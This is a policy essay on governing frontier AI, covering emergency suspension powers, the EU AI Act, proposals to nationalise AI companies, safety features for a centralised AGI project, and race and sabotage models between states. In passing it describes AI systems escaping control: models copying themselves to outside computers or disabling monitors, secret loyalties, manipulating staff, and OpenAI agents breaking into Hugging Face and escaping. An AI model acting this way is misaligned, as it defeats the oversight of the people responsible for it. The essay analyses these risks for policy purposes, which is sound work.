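Any law that lets officials stop a model has to define the danger, and Dwarkesh Patel objects that a government could abuse vague terms such as "catastrophic risk". A president might call a model a threat to national security because it refuses to help with mass surveillance, or say that a model is manipulating the public because it criticises the government.

Amodei's proposals partly address this, since his four risks exclude political opinions and he asks for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But a government could still interpret "loss of control" to include a model's refusal to follow an unlawful order. Measurable definitions would help. A law on biological weapons could require testers to show that a model raises novices' success at listed laboratory tasks by a stated amount, an effect Hong and colleagues tried to measure. A law on loss of control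 could list particular acts, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or disabling its monitors.

Procedural rules can limit the abuse of government powers where legal definitions fail to. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of model parameters should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether parameters count as speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when some states still licensed films. A censor had to decide quickly and then go to court to justify a ban, rather than wait for the film-maker to sue. The same rule for AI would put the cost and the burden of proof on the government. It would also give a judge the evidence that nobody outside the government could examine in June.

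### Limits on the government's own AI

Powers over companies do not stop a state from misusing its own AI, and some could make that misuse easier. Amodei therefore also proposes limits on the state. He argues that fully autonomous weapons should respond to courts, legislation and senior human officers instead of blindly following orders. A court or legal review panel might control an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise lawful oversight. He would ban the use of these weapons inside the country, including by the police, and stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk to analyse with AI.

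His most unusual proposal is that people whom the government sues, regulates or otherwise acts against should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI that officials use in the case. A small firm in a tax dispute could then match the tax office's research. But this proposal conflicts with secret testing. If only the government had a new model, officials would have to either give the firm access to it or not use it in that case.

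Amodei also says that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that AI companies need more internal checks than ordinary firms. Anthropic has a trust intended to hold it to its mission. The trust may be useful, but Anthropic created it itself, and a legislature could not rely on every competitor to do the same.

### Europe's powers and the proposed American ban

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. Developers of the most capable models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company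 with sales of €50 billion would risk a fine of €1.5 billion. The company can appeal to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers are stronger than the American ones on paper and have much better checks. But the Act defines the "systemic risks" that can lead to a recall very broadly. They include harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, which is the kind of wording Patel distrusts. The Act also exempts AI used only for military or national-security purposes, so it offers little protection against an AI-enabled coup.

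US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalize today's AI. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This ban would address Cotra's scenario of a runaway leader more directly, but lawmakers would have to distinguish the banned systems from the AI that now writes most of the leading companies' code.

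Each measure rests on a different view of how large the danger is.

| Measure | What the government can do | What it assumes about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| September commitment | Nothing new | Companies can see it and manage it themselves |
| June order | Examine a model for up to 30 days if the developer agrees | It is mainly hacking, and defenders need only a short head start |
| EU's AI Act | Investigate, fine, restrict or recall | It is serious and varied, but a regulator can correct most failures |
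| Amodei's proposals | Block or reverse a release because of four risks | It resembles the danger from aircraft or drugs, which could kill many people but which testers can usually find |
| Proposed ban | Stop development | It is too large for any test to make development safe |

The choice between a licence and a ban depends heavily on whether people could recover from a mistake. Suppose that tests catch 95 per cent of dangerous models and that companies submit ten such models over several years. The chance of catching all ten is about 60 per cent (0.95 to the power of 10), so there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one gets through. If that model helps criminals to hack, the government can recall it and victims can rebuild their systems, but it may be impossible to recall a superintelligence that acts against people, like the one in *AI 2027*.

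Whether a ban on superintelligence seems reasonable therefore depends on how likely someone thinks such a system is to escape control. Amodei takes a middle position. He writes that the strongest systems may soon look more like nuclear materials than aircraft and may then need harsher rules, but he doesn't want to write those rules yet. His approach assumes that a warning will come early enough for a legislature to act. Ball and Wiblin disagreed about this assumption, and Amodei himself says that Congress can take several years to act.

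### An emergency power with an end date

Legislators can prepare for a late warning by granting a temporary power in advance. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model for a short time, provided that the government discloses the restriction, courts can review it and perhaps Congress can overturn it.

Such a law could let officials suspend a model immediately for, say, seven days if they had evidence of one of a few listed dangers. They would have to give the company written reasons at once and publish as much of them as they safely could. They would need a judge's approval to extend the suspension, and the hearing would be closed if the evidence was secret. The same standard would apply to every company's models. The government can't recall an open-weight model once it has been published, so developers would have to submit these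 models for testing first.

Under a law like this, the Commerce Department could still have switched off Fable 5 on 12 June, but by 19 June it would have had to show a judge that Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models still on sale.

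## Government ownership of advanced AI

Even when a government can test, delay or withdraw a model, the company that made it still owns it. Some people want the government to own the leading companies, or to replace them with a project of its own. Some of these people fear China and others fear American billionaires, and the two groups would run the technology in very different ways.

### From pressure to a single project

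Nationalisation usually means that a government takes over a company and runs it. In soft nationalisation, the government gains increasing control through contracts, rules and pressure, without owning the company. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports Fortune's view that the Department of War's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic would, if carried out, have been "a sort of soft nationalization". A government could go further, still without owning shares, by stationing officials inside a company or by approving its largest training runs and its choice of chief executive.

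| Form | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalisation | Influence over particular decisions | The request to delay GPT-5.6 in June 2026 |
| Small shareholding | Some of the profits | 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel |
| Half the voting shares | Power to block decisions | Senator Bernie Sanders's bill |
| Seizure | Ownership and management | President Truman's takeover of steel mills in 1952 |
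| Single project | Control of all the most advanced work | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs |

A single project also requires the government to stop all other projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions about AI policy, expects a successful national project to absorb friendly developers and block hostile ones. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the US government might do this without nationalising any companies, by using the Defense Production Act to claim most of the available computing power, though lawyers disagree about whether it could. Several governments could also own a project jointly, an idea that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores.

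### Public shareholdings

Shares are the form of ownership Washington has discussed most seriously. The government already owns parts of chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) says the government often got these shares in return for federal money originally meant to come without such conditions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested a government stake in his company to Trump in early 2025. By July 2026 he was offering 5 per cent and hoped other AI companies would do the same, but Tom's Hardware reported that none had agreed.

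Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Fortune (2026)). His office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year. These payments would cost about $340 billion a year, just under 5 per cent of the fund. The public would also get half the seats on each company's board, so that it could block harmful decisions.

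A 5 per cent holding gives the government money but almost no control. Holding half the votes would give it control, but it would also lose much more money if it used that control in ways that lowered share prices. For example, if a safety order cut the price of AI shares by a tenth, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, about two years of dividends. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that even a small holding would give the government a financial interest in whether it limits the release of an OpenAI model.

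For this reason, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who share the senator's aims and do not oppose his plan outright, think there are better ways to achieve those aims. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they argue that Norway's large holdings in oil companies have made its government slower to act on climate change. They would tax the AI companies and have public institutions build competing models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warns instead that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that could end in officials using AI to watch Americans and enforce political conformity (Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

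### Owning the technology or overruling its owners

A state can have a monopoly on force without owning every weapon, as long as it can overrule the private owners. Shareholders own Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35 fighter, but this doesn't threaten the American state because the air force has the planes, pilots and bombs. The company does have some leverage over the military, which never acquired all the technical data it would need to maintain the F-35 by itself. An AI company is in a stronger position than an arms manufacturer because it keeps a working copy of every system it sells.

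Nuclear power plants are a closer comparison, because their owners keep the dangerous machine. From 1946 the government owned all the material that could fuel a reactor or a bomb, but Congress let companies own reactors from 1954 and fuel from 1964. Today the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees 54 plants with a staff of nearly 3,000. It requires designers to show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, and it won't license a commercial plant without emergency plans. Its inspectors work at the plants. The NRC can also shut down a plant the government doesn't own. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the reactors stayed off for about two years.

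But unlike a reactor, a model that is much better at hacking than the government's own systems might help its owner resist an order to shut it down. A regulator can measure a reactor's temperature, but nobody can reliably measure whether a model is secretly loyal to someone. Licensing therefore works for AI only while inspectors can find out what a company has and the government can stop the company before it does serious harm.

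Ownership wouldn't guarantee control either. The Russian state fully funded the Wagner Group, but Wagner still marched on Moscow. A government that bought OpenAI would rely on the same few hundred researchers to tell it what the models could do. Premise 2 therefore supports ownership only where inspection and orders have failed or are about to fail, and where ownership would work better.

### The security case for a government project

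Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover of advanced AI in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 and wrote that "No startup can handle superintelligence." His main reason was that he expected the companies' poor security to let key discoveries leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He also thought that a technology that could decide a war belonged under a military chain of command.

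Aschenbrenner's readers disagree about how much government ownership he meant. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls what he described the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history, while Buteau says he did not necessarily mean literal nationalisation. Aschenbrenner suggested that the companies might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed do. By December 2026, before the period he named had begun, the government had become deeply involved, as he expected, but through contracts, export orders and informal requests.

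Aschenbrenner usually opposes heavy government involvement in industry. He accepts it for advanced AI partly because American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years". But one of those checks has been that soldiers and officials could refuse orders, and a project that built AI to replace them would remove it.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also wanted to beat China. In November 2024, the first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (MeriTalk). The Commission proposed long-term contracts and funding for leading AI and cloud companies, which is less state ownership than the name suggests. The original Manhattan Project also relied on companies, which ran many of the government-owned factories. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works for a fee of one dollar.

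Altman's reason for considering government ownership is legitimacy. In a public Q&A on X after OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, he said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current course. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) attributes this view to his belief that an elected government should outrank "unelected private companies".

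Altman did not apply the principle consistently. In the same session he promised that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal. A developer asked Katherine Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether its contracts would oblige it to give the Department access to an AGI. She said no, because "We control which models we deploy". OpenAI was keeping the kind of veto that the Department had just punished Anthropic for keeping. Altman's argument is still stronger than his conduct suggests. If a technology can overrule a government, voters have a claim to choose who commands it, regardless of what China does.

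### The left's case

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist and longtime critic of the American security state, wants the government to seize AI companies without compensation. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. A follow-up column, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, describes the issue as "a sovereignty question". Noah Smith similarly argues that a private company must not hold the equivalent of a nuclear bomb, but Ackerman objects to the owners' wealth as well as their power.

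He had set out a method a year earlier in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. The companies say that AI is essential to national security. When the investment bubble bursts and they ask for a rescue, he wants the government to accept that claim and impose terms just short of confiscation. He hopes socialists will be in charge by then. But the Pentagon would have control, and a later president could use that control in ways he would hate.

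*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues for public ownership from nearly the opposite premise, that the two companies may never make a lasting profit because models lose their value within months and competitors give similar ones away. It proposes that Congress save what is useful if investors abandon the companies. Public laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres. The models would carry no advertising and use only properly licensed training data. Schneier and Sanders consider the pursuit of AGI fanciful and would drop it.

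The people who favour government ownership could not share a project, because Aschenbrenner's would be secret and race towards superintelligence, while Schneier and Sanders want an open one that doesn't try to build it. Only the arguments from China, legitimacy and private weapons have much to do with the monopoly on force. Schneier and Sanders argue for a public service, like a water company, and someone could accept their argument even if AI posed no danger.

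### Why seizure might fail

The first obstacle is legal. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress let the president's power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act lapse the following year. Ackerman would like Congress to restore that power. Even if Congress did, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay fairly for any property it took.

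That payment would be enormous. Private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion in mid-2026 (The Decoder), which is most of what the United States spends on its military in a year. Google's AI laboratory is part of a much larger company, and its models are used throughout Google's search and cloud businesses, so the government would first have to decide which parts to buy. When France nationalised banks and industrial groups in 1982, its Constitutional Council made the government raise the compensation, and a later government began selling the companies in 1986.

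The price of an AI company would be low after a crash, as Ackerman, Schneier and Sanders all hope. But a company that has run out of money is not much of a rival to the state. A company about to become a rival would probably be at its most expensive and most able to resist a government takeover.

Money wouldn't secure the staff either. jhallard, who spent several years as an engineer at a frontier company, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that nobody there has a written recipe for a leading model. Researchers depend on habits, hunches and luck, and a team that works well may stop working when a few people leave. California law lets researchers join a competitor at will, and many are already rich enough not to care about the salary. Meta hired star researchers with enormous pay packages but had still not caught up when jhallard wrote.

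jhallard imagines what would follow if the government forced Anthropic to train a model without its refusals:

1. Staff deliver the model, but they work shorter hours and take twice as long as usual.
2. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganise.
3. Investors worry about political interference, and the company can no longer raise the money it has promised to spend on computing.
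4. The government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats. Classified work divides the staff into those with security clearance and those without.
5. Customers move to better models, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

The story is invented, and each step depends on staff resenting the takeover. Most Manhattan Project scientists wanted to be there. After the Anthropic dispute, 856 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed a letter opposing the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human supervision, so a project with those aims would probably lose people. A project aimed at safety might attract some of the employees who now think their companies' strongest models are too dangerous to release. If the government took over every leading American company at once, people who left would have no domestic competitor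 to join.

The objection weakens as AI takes over more of the research. A government that seized a data centre in 2024 would have got chips and a model that would soon be out of date. If models can build their successors, a government that seizes them also gets most of the research capacity, even if the company's staff resign. Staff knowledge therefore protects a company least when the case for taking it over is strongest, though the government would have to trust models that someone else had trained.

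jhallard expects business customers to leave when political risk rises, and foreign customers would have more reason to. The United States and several allies kept the Chinese company Huawei out of their mobile networks because they feared that the Chinese government could give it orders. A German hospital could have the same fear about an AI company owned by the US government. An American export order has already cut off foreign users from Claude Fable 5 overnight. If foreign customers moved to open-weight models, the project would lose revenue, and the US government would know less about who was using advanced AI.

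### Safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features intended to make AGI development less dangerous if the United States centralises it. She takes no position on whether the United States should do so.

- *Reporting.* Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever they scale up a model by a set amount, and whenever it shows an ability on a list. Urgent warnings go to the president through a channel like the one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which cut delivery from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff can also dissent through a representative who keeps their name secret.
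- *Pauses.* Any technician can stop a training run at once. More senior people have to approve a longer stop, and only the board can settle a serious dispute.
- *A board.* Civilian experts, with legal authority from Congress, decide whether the project may train a larger model or put one to a new use.
- *Auditors and risk monitors.* One team checks whether the safety work is any good. Another only estimates the risk, so that nobody has to judge a danger and defend a schedule at the same time.
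- *A geopolitics division.* It follows foreign projects and plans for crises, including theft of the model and an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- *A verification project.* A national laboratory works on ways to check that countries are obeying a treaty to limit AI.
- *A plan for automated research.* The board sets limits on what AI may do in building its successor.

The pause rule copies one in Toyota's factories, where any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to stop the line. False alarms would waste little time. If each of 1,000 staff wrongly stopped a run once in a hundred years, the project would have about ten needless stops a year. If senior staff ended each one within an hour, the project would lose at most about ten hours a year. The person who carries out the order to pause would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

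To restart, the team would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a complete one for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A single project could pause more easily than a company can, because no domestic competitor would overtake it in the meantime.

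These features would protect most against loss of control. They would also help prevent reckless use by the project's own staff, and the verification work could make a joint slowdown with China possible. They would do much less to stop a president who wanted to use the AI to stay in power, because a safe model that obeyed the president would pass every checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful, and leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her proposals.

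The board's independence is also uncertain. She models its appointments on the NRC and on a similar board for nuclear weapons sites, where no party can hold more than three of the five seats. In June 2025 Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason. A president who could do the same to the AI board could replace the members who voted to keep a model switched off.

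### One project or several companies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that advanced AI development should be merged because companies are less secure than states, lack adequate protection against misuse, and push one another to hurry. It favours a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments that would do the largest training runs in one place and require several parties to agree on decisions.

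Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively reach the opposite conclusion in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They agree that a single project would reduce racing among Western companies. But competition also has benefits, because companies examine one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling all the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave time for a pause, or it might prompt China to pool its own. One project would have fewer systems to defend, but foreign spies would try harder to get in.

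They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No competitor would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing or discover a hidden loyalty. The project would also work closely with one president. Companies in a competitive market have to sell their best models to survive, but the project wouldn't, so everyone else would have weaker AI. A law could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but its leaders could later abandon that policy.

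Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each of four competing companies has a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe through an escape, a theft or carelessness. The chance that at least one does so is about 11.5 per cent. Merging them into one project with a 3 per cent risk would cut the total by 8.5 percentage points. If a seizure of power would be equally bad, the merger is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a seizure of power by less than 8.5 points. Now suppose that good regulation cuts the risk to 1 per cent for each company, and that the single project would also have a 1 per cent risk. The combined risk from the four companies is then 3.9 per cent, and merging them reduces it by only 2.9 points, so better regulation weakens the case for a single project.

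Nobody knows the real figures, but some evidence would move them.

| Question | Favours one project | Favours several companies |
|---|---|---|
| Do promises and laws slow the race at home? | Companies break common limits when they are ahead | Companies wait at the limits, and inspectors confirm it |
| Can private companies keep their models from spies? | Thefts continue despite government help | Companies meet government security standards |
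| How would China respond to a merger? | It carries on much as before | It merges its own developers and speeds up |
| Would power stay divided without a merger? | One company is pulling far ahead | The leaders stay a few months apart |
| Can anyone restrain a government project? | A board stops a project that the president wants, and he accepts it | Presidents dismiss or ignore such boards |

As of late 2026, the leading public models are similar in capability, and officials who displease the president can lose their jobs. Both facts favour leaving advanced AI to several companies rather than the government. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents and the reports about uncontrollable internal models favour government ownership, because they suggest that competing companies are not being careful enough. However, regulators have barely begun to try milder remedies than ownership.

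A government can merge several companies later if regulation fails, but breaking up a single project would need the consent of the people who run it, or someone strong enough to overrule them. This is a reason to keep several developers for now, unless one company begins to pull ahead of the others quickly. In that case, by the time the evidence is clear, the government may no longer be able to take the company over.

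## Security between states

A government can license, inspect or buy every AI company in its territory and still have no authority over a laboratory abroad. Under Premise 2, protection requires a monopoly on force, but nobody has one over the whole world. The United Nations Security Council can authorise force, but it has no army of its own, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

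Hobbes recognized that kings had no common power above them and compared them to gladiators who keep their weapons pointed at one another. He thought ordinary people suffered little from this because each king protected his own subjects' work. His reasoning assumes that the danger from abroad is an army, which another army can stop. But fallout from the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 set off alarms at a Swedish power plant two days later, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. An engineered virus, or an AI system that escaped its developer, could spread further and do far more harm. A state with a complete monopoly on force at home could still be unable to prevent that harm.

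### How one state's protection threatens another

Defensive AI can create what political scientists call a security dilemma. Suppose a country builds an AI that finds weaknesses in its own power grid, so that engineers can repair them. Its neighbour knows the same AI could find weaknesses in the neighbour's grid, so it builds one too. The first country now faces a neighbour with an AI that can attack power grids, so it builds a better one.

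*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that AI makes the security dilemma worse. States that cannot tell defence from offence assume the worst, and AI progress is largely hidden in code and data, which nobody can count like missiles.

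A numerical example shows when fear leads to a race and when it leads to restraint. Two equal states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. A state that races alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. Racing also risks a catastrophe that would hurt both states equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if one state races and 12 per cent if both do, because each then hurries more.

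| This country | Its rival | Result for this country if a catastrophe costs it 50 | Result if a catastrophe costs it 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | +5 | −10 |
| Holds back | Races | −15 | −30 |
| Races | Races | −6 | −24 |

If the harm from the catastrophe would be 50, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up with a payoff of −6, although each would have had 0 if both had held back. This can happen even if neither state is aggressive. If the harm would be 200, each state does best by copying its rival, so mutual restraint can last, provided each can see that the other is holding back.

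### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, even the prospect of global ruin will not stop it. The model, published in December 2025, has two identical players, such as the United States and China. The first to deploy AGI, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI does what its makers intended and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. The expected results are:

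leader = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster is the same for the leader and the follower, so it doesn't affect which position is better. Suppose that the prize is worth 10, the winner takes all of it, deployment costs the leader 1, the AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and each player would lose 100 in a disaster. The leader's expected payoff is −13 and the follower's is −20, so going first is better by 7. If each player would lose 200 in a disaster, the payoffs are −33 and −40, and the difference is still 7.

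In this example, where a disaster causes a loss of 100, a player wants to go first if the prize is worth more than 1.25. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these figures the suicide region, because players in it deploy even though their expected payoff is negative. Doubling the loss from a disaster widens the region, because the top rises to 51.25 while the bottom stays at 1.25.

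A government that thinks itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it expects the rival's AGI to be only 70 per cent likely to be safe, letting the rival go first is worth −30, and going first is better by 17. The incentive is the opposite in nuclear war. A country that decides against a first strike can usually expect to survive, so the more destructive the war would be, the more reason it has to wait.

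The result depends on leaving out the option not to deploy. If neither player deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −13. Tan omits this option because the model describes a race that has already started, in which each player assumes the other will keep making progress. A RAND model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, which the paper discusses, lets states choose before the race starts. In that model, restraint can last if the risk of a misaligned AGI outweighs what the first mover stands to gain, as in the last column of the table above. The two models differ mostly on whether the United States and China can still stop.

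Tan suggests changing the payoffs. The follower could receive a share of the prize, but in the example the share would have to be about 49 per cent to make the players as cautious as their joint interest requires. Alternatively, a regulator could make the leader post a bond, which it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. The ideal bond would be twice the cost of global ruin, which nobody could afford, though a smaller one would help. But no regulator could collect a bond from the United States or China, and the problem arises because states have no such authority above them.

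The paper also predicts that a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", will not end the race unless it leads to changes like these. OpenAI also called its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot". After a second escape, the company paused its most advanced training for 11 days, then resumed. One company's behaviour is weak evidence about states, but it fits the prediction so far.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

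A shared catastrophe doesn't deter the players in Tan's model because it hurts both equally. A penalty that fell only on the state that went first could deter them. Hendrycks and colleagues think that rival states can impose one by sabotage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. It works as follows:

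1. A state begins a project to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals see a threat to their survival however the project ends. If the state loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dictate terms to them.
3. The rivals spy on the project, for example by hacking the developers' phones or chat software.
4. They sabotage it secretly. They might blackmail an employee into tampering with the training data, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
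5. If that fails, they attack the data centres' cooling systems or power plants with software. As a last resort they bomb the data centres or threaten other targets.
6. Every state can foresee this, so none of them begins.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the superpowers are already in this position. Nobody can reliably defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave it open to spies and hackers.

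"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states make the threat of attacks on AI projects safer by telling one another which acts would provoke which response, and by building large data centres far from cities. It also proposes that states allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots. An AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the project breaks the rules, without revealing its secrets. The standoff is meant to be temporary and to give states a reason to agree on such checks.

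### Whether the threat would work

Past cases give some reason to doubt that superpowers would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. Another of their examples, the Stuxnet computer worm, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. Sabotage may therefore delay a project without stopping it, although a delay could be very valuable if rivals used it to negotiate.

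A state also has to find the project in time. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and another contributor to the RAND collection, notes that knowing where chips are doesn't show what they are being used for. One country may rent chips in another, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. In 2026, OpenAI's own leaders did not know for weeks how far their agents had strayed, so a foreign spy agency could easily miss an important change. If AI had sped up the project's research, the agency might also have very little time to detect it.

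Secret sabotage is a poor deterrent because a threat works only if the other side knows about it. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives saboteurs cover. For the same reason, a developer whose run fails because of an ordinary bug might blame a rival and retaliate.

States would also have to agree on what justifies an attack. A nuclear test is an obvious event, but AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about fully autonomous AI research, rather than AI that helps human researchers. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, and nobody has said how much human involvement would keep a project below the threshold for attack. If states set the threshold low, they will have to threaten companies for what they do today, and if they set it high, they may attack too late. Locke would also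 object that each state would judge its own case, since the state that calls a rival's project dangerous is the one that attacks it.

Escalation is the most serious problem. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China means attacking a nuclear-armed country, and the data centre may serve hospitals and banks as well as researchers. Cyberattacks are less provocative, which is why the paper recommends them over bombing, but the risk grows with each attack. If each act of sabotage had a 2 per cent chance of starting a war, twenty would carry a combined risk of about 33 per cent. Brundage adds that the nuclear powers had years to develop hotlines and shared expectations, whereas the balance in AI can change within weeks or months.

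MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a way to keep the peace. Its best feature is the demand for inspections, which would be useful even without the threat of sabotage.

### Before AGI or after it

The RAND collection includes conflicting views about when the danger is greatest. Kreps thinks it is greatest during the long period before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Fast, visible progress would shorten it. AGI might then help keep the peace, for example by predicting how an opponent would interpret a blockade.

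Brundage thinks speed is the problem. Companies cut corners when they race, and he notes that outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies used to hold some models back for months. Armies would face the same pressure to move fast, and so to let AI make decisions. He fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other before any human understands what is happening. He also fears that a state might attack first because it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

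Events since 2025 support parts of both arguments. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. His timetable now looks much closer to correct. OpenAI's failure to use its reasoning monitors in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in is also the kind of carelessness he described. But nobody outside the leading companies knows how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, which is the uncertainty that worries Kreps. She assumes that governments will be able to see test results and the scale of training. A racing state has good reasons to hide both, as she partly concedes, so a fast race could easily be secret.

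James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that the arrival of AGI would decide who dominates the world. A country without AGI could still disconnect its nuclear command from outside networks, choose its war plans by tossing a coin, or smuggle a bomb into an enemy city as criminals smuggle drugs. The country with AGI could never fully test a strike meant to destroy all its opponent's weapons at once. If he is right, a country that loses the race to build AGI would keep its independence, and states have much less reason to race or to sabotage one another. Fearon is more worried about terrorists with biological weapons.

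Karl Mueller warns in the same collection, however, that a false belief in a rival's coming superiority could also start a war. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is far more sceptical about AGI but has a related fear, that governments will overestimate military AI and stumble into long wars. He put the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 have made that estimate hard to defend, but his fear does not depend on it.

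### States that depend on foreign AI

Most countries have no frontier AI company and would watch such a race from outside. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) quotes a warning from a note co-written by Yoshua Bengio that countries without leading models or the hardware to train them will have to choose "between dependence and weakness". The call asks mid-sized economies to cooperate so that they can avoid both. The American export order on Claude Fable 5 showed how suddenly dependence can harm a country.

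A country that uses foreign AI to guard its networks, direct its drones and assign its police officers keeps its authority, because its own laws still determine who may use force. It loses its independence, but many states have managed without that. Iceland, for example, has no army and relies on its allies for defence, but its government still holds the monopoly on force in Iceland because its own police can enforce the law there.

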